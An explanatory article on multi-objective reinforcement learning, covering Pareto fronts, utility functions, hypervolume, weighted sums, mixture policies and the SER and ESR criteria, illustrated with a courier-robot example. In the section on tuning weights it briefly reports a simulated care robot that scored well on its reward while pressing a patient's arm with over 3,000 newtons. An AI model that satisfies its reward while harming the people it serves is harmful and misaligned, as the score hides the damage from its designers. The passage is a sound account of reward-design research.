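# Multi-objective reinforcement learning: combining conflicting rewards into one utility

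## Vector rewards and the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In its standard form, the reward is a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate number for each of the designers' goals, such as speed, low energy use or safety, and studies how a program should act when these goals conflict. In a typical case, the operators of a dam want to meet the demand for water downstream without flooding the shores of the reservoir. A fuller reservoir makes it easier to meet demand but increases the risk of flooding.

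Engineers commonly avoid the conflict by combining the rewards into one number by hand. They attach a penalty to floods and a bonus to power output, train the program, look at what it does, change the numbers and train again. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this process semi-blind and object that it leaves engineers to decide a trade-off that a government or a water board should decide. Their evidence includes two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first, from 2012, used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The second, from 2013, tried several ways of combining the two aims and found some policies better than those of the first. This is only one device, but it shows how a designer can settle for an acceptable policy without knowing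 whether better ones exist.

### From one reward to several

The *agent* learns and makes decisions, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the *state*, the facts about the present situation that affect what happens next, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic if it draws the action at random, with fixed probabilities for each state.

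The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, an episode being one run from start to finish, such as a working day. Most formulations discount it:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is near 0, only the next reward matters, and when it is near 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns from one run to the next. The *value function* $v^\pi(s)$ is the average, or expected, return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$.

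The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, write the multi-objective version, the MOMDP, as $M = (S, A, p, \mathbf{r}, \mu, \gamma)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $p$ the probabilities of moving from one state to another, $\mathbf{r}$ the reward function, $\mu$ the distribution of starting states and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Only the reward function differs from the ordinary process, because $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ is a vector with one entry per objective instead of a single number.

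Returns and values are also vectors, with each entry computed separately. Suppose a three-step episode yields the rewards (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first entry of the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81 and the second is 0 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 2.61, so the return is (1.81, 2.61).

### Policies that no ranking settles

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a courier robot whose two objectives are the number of deliveries made and the units of energy saved out of a fixed daily allowance. Each day is one episode, and rewards are not discounted. The robot can follow one of four deterministic policies.

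| Policy | What the robot does | Deliveries | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drives at full speed all day | 10 | 0 |
| B | stays parked in its dock | 0 | 10 |
| C | drives a short round slowly | 4 | 4 |
| D | drives a similar round with a detour | 3 | 3 |

With a single reward, any two policies that start from the same state are comparable: either one has the higher value or they tie. Vector rewards can leave two policies with no ranking. For example, A beats C on deliveries by 10 to 4 but loses on energy by 0 to 4, and these values don't show which objective matters more. Five of the six pairs among the four policies have this kind of conflict, and only C and D can be ranked. Mathematicians call an ordering *partial* when it leaves some pairs unranked.

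*Pareto dominance* is the name for the comparison that does come out. A policy $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for some } i.$$

The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C. Being on the front is only weak evidence that a policy is a good choice. B makes no deliveries, but it is on the front because no other policy saves as much energy. D makes more deliveries than B and saves more energy than A, so it would be on the front if C did not dominate it.

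A front also depends on which policies are allowed. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show this with an example adapted from White (1982). It has one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) each time the agent takes them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, repeating one action forever gives (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10), and none of these dominates another. But an agent that alternates between the first two actions gets about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates (10, 10). To alternate, the agent has to know whether the current step is odd or even, and the state does not contain that information. With a single reward and an unlimited horizon, tracking the step never helps, because some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal. For now, the courier picks one of its four policies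 and keeps to it.

### The utility function

Choosing one of the three candidates requires information about what the user wants. The *utility function* $u$, which much of the literature calls a scalarisation function, provides this information by turning a vector into a single number. Mertens and colleagues point out that we must also decide whether $u$ applies to each step's reward, each episode's return or the average return. In this section, $u$ applies to the policy's value vector, which is the average return.

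One owner counts a delivery as worth three units of energy, so $u$ is three times the deliveries plus the energy saved. A scores 30, C 16, D 12 and B 10. Another owner judges a day by whichever objective came out worse, so $u$ is the smaller of the two numbers. C then scores 4, D scores 3, and A and B score 0. The first owner would choose A and the second would choose C, so neither would choose D.

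No reasonable owner would prefer D to C. Nearly all work in the field assumes that utility is *increasing*, meaning that more of one objective, with no less of any other, never makes the user worse off. If it always makes the user better off, $u$ is *strictly* increasing, and C always has higher utility than D. The second owner's function is not strictly increasing, since (10, 0) and (9, 0) both score zero. Under such a function, a dominated policy can tie for best but cannot be the only best policy. Either way, the front contains a best choice. Roijers and colleagues note that for some increasing utility functions, every policy on the front is best for some setting of the weights, the numbers that fix how much each objective counts. Someone who knows only that utility is increasing therefore cannot safely discard any policy on the front.

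### When one policy is enough

A user's utility function can sometimes be applied at the outset, so that an ordinary agent can be trained on the result. This seems to be the simplest approach, and some researchers hold that it is always possible, a position called the *reward hypothesis*. Roijers and colleagues split the conversion into two steps. The first is to write down the utility function, including its weights, and the second is to construct an ordinary decision process in which the expected return of every policy equals its utility. They describe three situations in which one of these steps fails or is not worth taking.

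In one scenario, the weights aren't known until it is too late to plan for them. A city plans its public transport to reduce both commuters' delays and pollution. Economists can express both in money, but the price of pollution credits changes every day, and replanning the whole network takes longer than a day. The planners do better to compute a set of policies in advance that includes the best one for any price, then look up the right one each morning. For the courier, the changing weight might be the price of electricity.

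Sometimes nobody can specify the weights, even later. For example, a new train line would speed up the network but spoil a fine view, and nobody can say what the view is worth, especially if a committee has to decide and its members disagree. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives, which is why decision analysts present the options before asking for preferences. This is their reply to the suggestion that the view's value could be inferred from house prices. Several policies are therefore needed here too, and the courier's owner would choose among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) after seeing all three.

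In the remaining case, the user's utility function is fully known, so only one policy is needed. But the function may be nonlinear. Standard learning methods rely on the utility of a sum being the sum of the utilities, which no longer holds when the function is nonlinear. Suppose utility is the smaller of two totals, and an agent must choose between a last reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3) so far, the first choice gives (7, 7) and a utility of 7, and the second gives (3, 8) and a utility of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the first choice gives (9, 4) and a utility of 4, and the second gives (5, 5) and a utility of 5. The right action depends on the past rewards, even though the state and the options are the same. One can add the past rewards to the state, but the number of states may then grow until the problem is intractable.

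Hayes and colleagues later added three more situations. In the first, the agent questions the user while it learns, and can end with a single policy. In the second, the user's preferences change over time, as when a new government inherits a long programme of military purchases, so the user needs several policies. In the third, the user also needs several policies, because they want to review their choice before acting on it. The review can change the problem. For example, a city that sees high pollution around a school may make pollution near schools a separate objective.

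### Deriving the solution set or assuming it

Many papers declare the Pareto front to be the solution without addressing these questions. Roijers and colleagues call this the *axiomatic* approach and argue for a *utility-based* one instead. It starts from what is known about the user's utility, whether the user needs one policy or several, and whether stochastic policies are acceptable. They note that choosing a patient's treatment at random, for example, may not be. The next step is to use these facts to derive a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function consistent with what is known about the user.

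In the courier example, assuming only that utility increases leaves A, B and C, so the front is derived rather than assumed. If the owner rejects any day without deliveries, B is eliminated. If the owner judges by the worse objective, only C remains. Roijers and colleagues find that just one of the combinations they consider requires the full front: the user needs several policies, all must be deterministic, and nothing is known about utility except that it increases. In the other cases, either a single policy or a convex coverage set is enough. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every possible weighted sum and is often much smaller than the full front.

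*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the utility-based approach as the more prevalent of the two, but objects that it requires a utility function that can be written down and known in advance. This objection fits algorithms that train against a specified family of functions better than it fits the approach as Roijers and colleagues stated it, since they allow the utility function to remain unstated until the user chooses. The more serious risk seems to be assuming the wrong utility function. If the engineers assume that the owner wants only deliveries, the owner will never see C. Computing the whole front avoids that mistake, but Hayes and colleagues consider the computation often prohibitive.

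### Hypervolume

An algorithm that produces several policies needs a different kind of score from one that produces a single policy. The most common is *hypervolume*, the volume of outcomes that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point $\mathbf{r}$ that is worse than all of them. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the measure of a union of boxes. When more is better, each box stretches from the reference point up to one policy's value:

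$$H(\mathcal{S}) = \text{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} [\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{V}^\pi]\Big)$$

For the reference point, *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a simple rule: on each objective, go below the worst value on the front by a tenth of the range. The courier's front runs from 0 to 10 on both objectives, which puts the reference point at (−1, −1). With two objectives the volume is an area, and one can cut it into vertical strips:

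- from −1 to 0 deliveries, B sets the height, and the strip measures 1 × 11 = 11;
- from 0 to 4, C sets the height, and the strip measures 4 × 5 = 20;
- from 4 to 10, only A reaches that far, and the strip measures 6 × 1 = 6.

The total is 37. Without C it would be 21, so C contributes 16. A and B contribute 6 each, and D contributes nothing because its box lies inside C's.

Hypervolume is attractive because it never contradicts dominance. If one set of outcomes is better than another in the Pareto sense, its hypervolume is larger. In 2020 Guerreiro and colleagues described this property as unique to hypervolume and its relatives, but *R2 v2* (2024) has since proposed another measure that has it for problems with two objectives. The main drawback Guerreiro and colleagues name is the amount of computation hypervolume requires. Strips are easy to add up in two dimensions, but for an arbitrary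 number of objectives the computation is #P-hard, so nobody expects an efficient exact method.

The reference point matters more to anyone reading results. Moving it from (−1, −1) to (−10, −10) raises the courier's total to 316, of which A and B now contribute 60 each and C still only 16. Rankings can also change. C alone beats the pair A and B by 25 to 21 from the nearer point, but loses by 196 to 300 from the farther one. With the reference point at (0, 0), A and B contribute nothing. *R2 v2* describes the general dilemma that a distant reference point favours the edges of the front, while a close one leaves out whatever lies beyond it.

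Hayes and colleagues also object that a gain in hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise. When they trained a set of policies for a simulated dam, one round of training nearly doubled the average utility to users but raised hypervolume by only 30%. They prefer the *expected utility metric*, which is the average utility across a range of possible users if each picks their favourite policy from the set. If the courier's owner is equally likely to care only about deliveries or to judge by the worse objective, the pair A and B scores (10 + 0)/2 = 5, C alone scores 4, and all three together score 7. The metric needs no reference point, but it does need a guess about who the users are, and a bad guess can mislead just as much. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both measures.

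## Weighted sums and the trade-offs they miss

The courier owner who counts a delivery as worth three units of energy is using a weighted sum, the simplest and most common utility function. *Linear scalarisation* multiplies the value of each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^\pi) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi = w_1V_1^\pi + w_2V_2^\pi + \cdots$$

By convention, the weights are positive and sum to 1, so this owner's weights of 3 and 1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing both by 4 changes the policies' scores but not their ranking.

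*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems in resource allocation, attributes the popularity of weighted sums to their simplicity. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that they are even more common than they appear. One algorithm it examines, C-MORL, maximises one objective while keeping the others within limits. Algebraically, this is a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

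### Why a weighted sum gives ordinary reinforcement learning

Weighting each reward and then taking the discounted sum gives the same result as weighting the return, so the designer can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives. In the three-step episode with rewards (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), $\gamma = 0.9$ and the return is (1.81, 2.61). Weighting the return gives 0.75 × 1.81 + 0.25 × 2.61 = 2.01. Weighting each reward first gives 0.75, 0.5 and 1, and their discounted sum is 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 2.01.

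Chance does not disturb this, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Roijers and colleagues put the argument in one line:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbf{w}\cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_t)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected return of an ordinary decision process with the same states, actions and probabilities, but with the single number $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_t$ as its reward. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), which studies a much wider class of utility functions, also lists this case as equivalent to standard reinforcement learning.

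Results about ordinary processes therefore carry over, including the guarantee of an optimal policy that is deterministic and *stationary* (dependent only on the current state). The agent doesn't need to remember past rewards, count steps or choose actions at random. It also doesn't matter whether the utility function applies to each step, each episode or the average, although this matters a great deal for other functions. Roijers and colleagues suggest that keeping the objectives separate during learning may still help in large problems, where the agent can only approximate values, because the separate values may be easier to estimate than their weighted sum.

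### Policies that no weight selects

When the weights are unknown, the designers need a policy ready for each possible choice. The *convex hull* is the set of policies that score highest for at least one choice of weights:

$$CH = \{\pi : \text{for some } \mathbf{w},\;\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for every } \pi'\}$$

A convex coverage set needs only one of these top-scoring policies for each choice of weights.

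For the courier, let $w$ be the weight on deliveries and $1-w$ the weight on energy saved. A is worth (10, 0) and scores $10w$. B is worth (0, 10) and scores $10(1-w)$. C is worth (4, 4) and scores $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$, whatever the weight. A scores at least 5 when $w$ is at least one half, and B does when $w$ is at most one half, so no weight makes C the best choice. D scores only 3. The hull therefore contains only A and B, although the Pareto front also contains C.

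Here the hull and the coverage set are the same, but ties can make them differ. Suppose the robot gained a fifth policy worth (5, 5). It would tie with A and B at $w = 0.5$ and lose at every other weight. The tie would put it in the hull, but a coverage set could leave it out.

A graph with one objective on each axis shows why no weighted sum selects C. Outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and a higher score moves the line outwards without changing its slope. The best policy is the last point the line touches. C lies behind the straight line from A to B, so the moving line always reaches A or B after it has passed C. If C were worth (6, 6), it would lie in front of the line from A to B and have the highest score for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

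A front is *concave* where it bends inwards like this, and no choice of weights gives a deterministic policy inside the bend the highest weighted sum. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for the general result that weighted sums reach every part of the front only if the curve is convex. They minimise their objectives, so their convex curve corresponds to a front that bulges outwards when more is better. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that the same limitation applies to reinforcement learning and supplied three test problems with known fronts.

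How many trade-offs a weighted sum misses in practice depends on the shape of the front. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine loses a point for every move and finds more valuable treasure farther away. The front is concave and has ten solutions. Training with 11 evenly spaced weight settings found two of them, the nearest treasure and the farthest. In theory, a weighted sum can reach only those two ends, so a finer grid of weights would not have helped. The two solutions still earned 97% of the full front's hypervolume, so missing the other eight barely lowered that score.

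In their other test, the agent collects three kinds of shape in a building with four rooms. The 64 weight settings produced at most 14 distinct solutions, so most training runs were redundant or failed. Even so, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71, against 49 for Chebyshev scalarisation, a nonlinear alternative that can reach concave regions. Nobody knows the true front of this problem, so it's impossible to tell how many solutions either method missed.

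A policy that is not optimal under any weighted sum can still be the one a user prefers. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no pair of prices makes it the most profitable. Likewise, anyone who prefers C to both A and B cannot have a linear utility function.

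### Tossing a coin

The case against weighted sums has so far assumed that the robot follows one deterministic policy. Suppose instead that the owner tosses a fair coin every morning and runs A on heads and B on tails. The average day then brings 5 deliveries and 5 units of energy saved, which dominates C. A *mixture policy* of this kind picks one of several deterministic policies at the start of each episode, with fixed probabilities. If the robot runs A with probability $p$, its value is

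$$p\,(10, 0) + (1-p)\,(0, 10) = (10p,\; 10(1-p)),$$

and any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6 dominates C.

Roijers and colleagues show that for every policy, some mixture of policies from a convex coverage set is at least as good on every objective. Mixtures of neighbouring policies in the set form a surface over the possible outcomes. If a policy lay beyond that surface, it would score higher than everything in the set for some choice of weights. But with fixed weights the problem is an ordinary decision process, which has a deterministic stationary optimum, and the set already contains a policy that scores as high. So no policy lies beyond the surface. If the user accepts random mixtures and judges by averages, a convex coverage set is therefore enough for any increasing utility function, including nonlinear ones. For example, the owner who judges by the worse objective would give the coin toss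 5 and C 4.

The mixed policies have to be neighbours. If the robot also had a policy worth (7, 7), that policy would dominate a coin toss between A and B, which would still give (5, 5). The useful mixtures would then combine A or B with the new policy.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for policies that randomise in every state instead of once at the start. They prove that the values of these policies form a convex set, which has no inward bends, so every value on the front is optimal for some weights. They present this as a correction to a belief held for more than a decade, but the older result still holds for deterministic policies. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, state that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be stochastic, but can miss some if they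 must be deterministic.

A mixture can be optimal for some weights and still be hard to find. At $w = 0.5$, A, B and every mixture of them score 5, so an agent trained on the weighted sum could end up with any of them. At $w = 0.51$ it should learn A, and at $w = 0.49$ it should learn B. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to deterministic policies, and that most learning algorithms also favour determinism.

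One solution is to train A and B separately and toss the coin outside the learning algorithm. Lu and colleagues instead add a strongly concave term to the reward, which favours spreading probability over several actions. Entropy, a standard measure of randomness, is a term of this kind. Suppose the courier's score includes five times the entropy of its choice between A and B. The best probability of A is then

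$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(20w-10)/5}},$$

which is 0.5 at $w = 0.5$ and about 0.6 at $w = 0.6$. The outcome now shifts gradually with the weight. But the agent no longer maximises what the owner asked for: at $w = 0.6$ the mixture has a weighted score of about 5.2, whereas A alone scores 6.

A mixture is unsuitable for users who rule out chance, as they may for a patient's treatment. In other cases, randomness is acceptable but each episode has to be balanced. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who may want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys, or on every one. With a coin toss, the courier robot either makes no deliveries or saves no energy on any given day. If a pharmacy on its route needs supplies daily, C is better than any mixture of A and B. Running A and B on alternate days would remove the chance, but the pharmacy would still go without supplies every other day.

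### What a weight controls

Weights cannot be read as percentages of importance. An owner who cares slightly more about deliveries than about energy might choose 0.51 and 0.49, expecting a nearly even compromise, but the robot would make ten deliveries and save no energy. Raising the weight on deliveries to 0.99 would change nothing, while lowering it to 0.49 would end deliveries.

A weight is better understood as part of an exchange rate. With weights of 0.75 for deliveries and 0.25 for energy, the owner would give up three units of energy for one more delivery, and the rate has to change if someone measures energy in different units. An exchange rate is a sensible way to describe preferences when the objectives have prices. In the mining example, the weights could be the day's price per kilo of each mineral, and the weighted sum would then equal the company's revenue.

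Even on a front without inward bends, outcomes don't change in proportion to the weights. Hayes and colleagues mention a power plant whose operators want to double its average output but find that doubling the weight on output doesn't achieve this. Similarly, a more versatile courier might have best outcomes that form a quarter circle, bulging outwards from (0, 10) to (10, 0). Doubling the weight on deliveries from 0.25 to 0.5 more than doubles deliveries, from 3.2 to 7.1. Doubling the weight again, to 1, raises them only to 10.

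Evenly spaced weights therefore tend to give unevenly spaced policies. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, correct for this by measuring how fast the outcome $\mathbf{f}(w)$ moves along the front as the weight changes. Adding up this speed gives the fraction of the front covered by the time the weight reaches $w$:

$$\Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w \lVert \mathbf{f}'(x)\rVert\,dx}{\int_0^1 \lVert \mathbf{f}'(x)\rVert\,dx}$$

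The weights at which $\Phi$ equals $0, 1/N, 2/N$ and so on split the front into $N$ equal lengths. Cutting the quarter circle into three equal arcs takes weights of 0, 0.37, 0.63 and 1, instead of the evenly spaced 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. On an unfamiliar problem, the algorithm estimates $\Phi$ from the distances between the outcomes it has found, chooses new weights and repeats. Jiang and colleagues report more even coverage than competing methods on simulated control tasks and in training language models. The theory assumes that the weights reach the whole front and that outcomes vary smoothly with them. The original courier example meets neither condition, because its outcome jumps from B to A and changing the spacing of the weights would not recover C.

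### Tuning weights by hand

Hayes and colleagues make five complaints about tuning a single reward until the engineer likes the result. The first is that the search is semi-blind, as the wet-clutch studies illustrated. Such tuning was common in research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), eight research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started from a linear reward and adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error.

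Computers now do much of this work. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, studies the results and revises the function. These rewards typically do far better than human-written ones, but most are still weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients, with diminishing gains. Automation makes the search faster, but it can still miss bad behaviour that the score doesn't measure. One simulated care robot scored well on scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

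The second complaint is that engineers end up making other people's trade-offs. The defender has a better answer here, which is to ask those people. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits the weights of a linear reward to people's choices between alternatives. Each choice rules out some weights. For example, an owner who prefers A to B must have a $w$ above 0.5. The choices can also reveal a preference that no weighted sum fits. Preferring C to A requires a $w$ below 0.4, and preferring C to B requires one above 0.6, so no weight fits an owner who prefers C to both.

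Hayes and colleagues also complain that a single number does little to explain an agent's behavior. If a household robot breaks a vase, its engineers might learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. With separate objectives, they could learn that swerving would have almost certainly saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. They could then ask whether the robot had overestimated the risk to the dog or its designers had weighted that risk too heavily. Defenders of a single reward can reply that engineers can still record each component, as some automated systems already do. Eureka, one of the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, gives the language model a record of how each component changed during training. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that the separate rewards are worth keeping.

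The most serious objection to weighted sums is that they can't represent some preferences. For a user who wants C every day, neither a person nor a language model can find the right weights by tuning, because none exist. Hayes and colleagues accept that the loss from using a weighted sum may be small in some applications. They are more worried about ethical matters, where many people may reject any formula that trades moral considerations against economic ones. Weighted sums are easiest to defend in problems like the mining company's revenue, where the exchange rates are real prices.

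Finally, preferences change, and an agent trained on one set of weights may need retraining. How serious this is depends on the cost of training and the size of the change. If the courier owner's weight on deliveries moves from 0.6 to 0.9, A remains the best policy, but if it moves from 0.55 to 0.45, the robot needs B. An owner who has trained only A can't know that the best policy changes from A to B at 0.5.

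## Whether utility is applied to each step, each episode or the average

Suppose again that the courier's owner judges by whichever objective scores worse. If the owner averages the rewards over many days and then applies this utility function, tossing a coin between A and B scores 5, while C scores 4. If the owner applies it to each day before averaging, the coin toss scores 0.

### Three criteria

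The *scalarised expected return* (SER) averages the return vectors over episodes and then applies the utility function. The *expected scalarised return* (ESR) applies the function to each episode's return and then averages. A third option, which Mertens and colleagues call returns of scalarised rewards, applies it to the reward at each step and adds up the results. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the return and $\mathbf{R}_t$ the reward at step $t$, the three are

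$$\text{SER: } u\big(E[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{ESR: } E\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big] \qquad \text{per step: } E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, u(\mathbf{R}_t)\Big]$$

All three scores are equal when $u$ is a weighted sum, as the previous section showed. Other functions can give three different scores and three different best policies.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which each episode has two steps. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. Utility is the smaller of the two objectives' undiscounted totals. The table lists scores for four ways of making the choice.

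| Choice at the second step | Average return | SER | ESR | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always (4, 0) | (6, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a fair coin toss | (4, 4) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| the same reward again | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| the reward not yet received | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The per-step score is always 0 because every reward contains a zero. Under SER, the last three policies score the same, although one of them ends every episode with nothing on one objective. Only under ESR does the agent that balances its totals score highest on its own. That agent has to remember the first reward, because the state at the second step is the same in either case. An agent that doesn't remember picks the wrong reward half the time and scores 2 under ESR. Under SER, choosing at random works as well as remembering. If the utility were a weighted sum with weights of 0.5, all four policies would score 4 on all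 three criteria.

The smaller-total function is *concave*, meaning the utility of an average outcome is never below the average of the outcomes' utilities. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that a policy's ESR is therefore at most its SER for any concave function. They also warn that an algorithm that does well on SER isn't guaranteed to do well on ESR. The agent that takes the same reward again is an extreme case, with the best possible SER and an ESR of 0.

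The choice of criterion can also change which of two options is better. In an example from *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021), one lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The other gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Utility is the sum of the squares of the two returns. The average returns are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), so the first lottery is better under SER, with a utility of 18 against 12.02. Under ESR the second is better, with an expected utility of 19.4 against 19, because the rare 10 contributes 100 when squared.

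### Which criterion fits

The choice depends on when the consequences are felt. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues describe a power plant with pollution limits. If the city limits the year's emissions, a clean day can offset a dirty one, and SER is the better fit. If the city fines the plant for each day above a limit, the operators should use ESR, with each day as an episode. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, contrasts a commuter, who cares about average travel time over months, with a patient who will have a treatment only once and gains nothing from a good average across other patients. The per-step criterion suits harm that doesn't add up across steps. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car's collisions, where many light bumps don't amount to the injuries from one hard crash.

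Hayes and colleagues report that SER is the usual criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning, while work on multi-objective games mostly uses ESR. A designer who follows the field's convention may therefore choose the wrong criterion for their problem.

Some problems seem to need utility applied to each step, each episode and the long-run average. Mertens and colleagues imagine a firm that assigns three workers to three tasks involving a toxic substance, every day for 30 days. Skilled workers absorb less. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, a large total over the month does slower harm, and a high long-run average causes chronic illness. The utility functions fall steeply around 25 units for a day and 400 for a month.

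The agent trained on the per-step criterion mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill. Without switching, the most skilled worker would absorb about 17.5 units a day, below the daily limit, but 525 in a month. The ESR agent rotated the workers, which kept monthly doses near 400 but sometimes broke the daily limit. The SER agent rotated two workers and left the least skilled one overexposed. Each criterion had its own learning algorithm, which may explain some of these differences, and only three training runs. When Mertens and colleagues searched for a policy that maximised the product of the three utilities, the least skilled worker did even more of the most toxic task. They conclude that the firm needs more staff or better protection, which an employer who looked only at ESR might have missed.

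### Why the Bellman equation fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a E\big[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the next reward and $s'$ is the next state. The equation relies on returns being sums. The reward the agent has already collected adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can compare options by their future rewards alone.

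Nonlinear utility removes this shortcut. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues express the problem under ESR as an inequality:

$$\max_\pi E\big[u(\mathbf{G}_{\text{past}} + \mathbf{G}_{\text{future}})\big] \;\neq\; u(\mathbf{G}_{\text{past}}) + \max_\pi E\big[u(\mathbf{G}_{\text{future}})\big]$$

Suppose the first step in Vamplew and Foale's example gave a reward of (4, 0). The left side is 4, because the agent can add (0, 4). The right side is 0 + 0, so an agent using it has no reason to prefer either action. The shortcut can also lead to the wrong action. In the earlier choice between (4, 4) and (0, 5), an agent using the shortcut always picks (4, 4), even if it has already collected (5, 0) and should take (0, 5).

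SER breaks the equation for another reason, which *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes as a need to optimise the whole policy at once. Suppose the courier runs A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and the owner's utility is the smaller of the two averages, $10p$ and $10(1-p)$. Running A more often raises the utility when $p$ is below one half and lowers it when $p$ is above. Whether A is a good choice this morning therefore depends on how often the courier chooses it on other mornings, and the state does not contain that information.

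Nonlinear utility can also cause problems for reward shaping, the common practice of adding small extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. With a single reward, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the extra rewards satisfy certain conditions. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) point out that this may no longer hold once a nonlinear function is applied to the combined rewards. They suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective.

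### When the best action depends on time

Chance is not necessary for these problems. In White's one-state example, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), alternating between the first two actions gave (15.8, 14.2) at $\gamma = 0.9$, against (10, 10) for the compromise action. Whether alternating wins depends on the discount factor. Taking the compromise action forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ on each objective. As Roijers and colleagues show, alternating between the other two actions, starting with (3, 0), is worth

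$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\; \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

The first entry is always larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The second is larger when $3\gamma > 1+\gamma$, that is, when $\gamma > 0.5$. The (0, 3) action always comes one step late, so heavy discounting reduces the second objective's return below that of the compromise. At $\gamma = 0.4$, alternating gives (3.57, 1.43) and the compromise gives (1.67, 1.67).

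For an owner who judges by the smaller total, alternating at $\gamma = 0.9$ is worth 14.2 under both SER and ESR. The two criteria agree because nothing is random. Under the per-step criterion, alternating is worth 0 and the compromise is worth 10. An owner who needs some of both objectives at every step would be right to choose the compromise.

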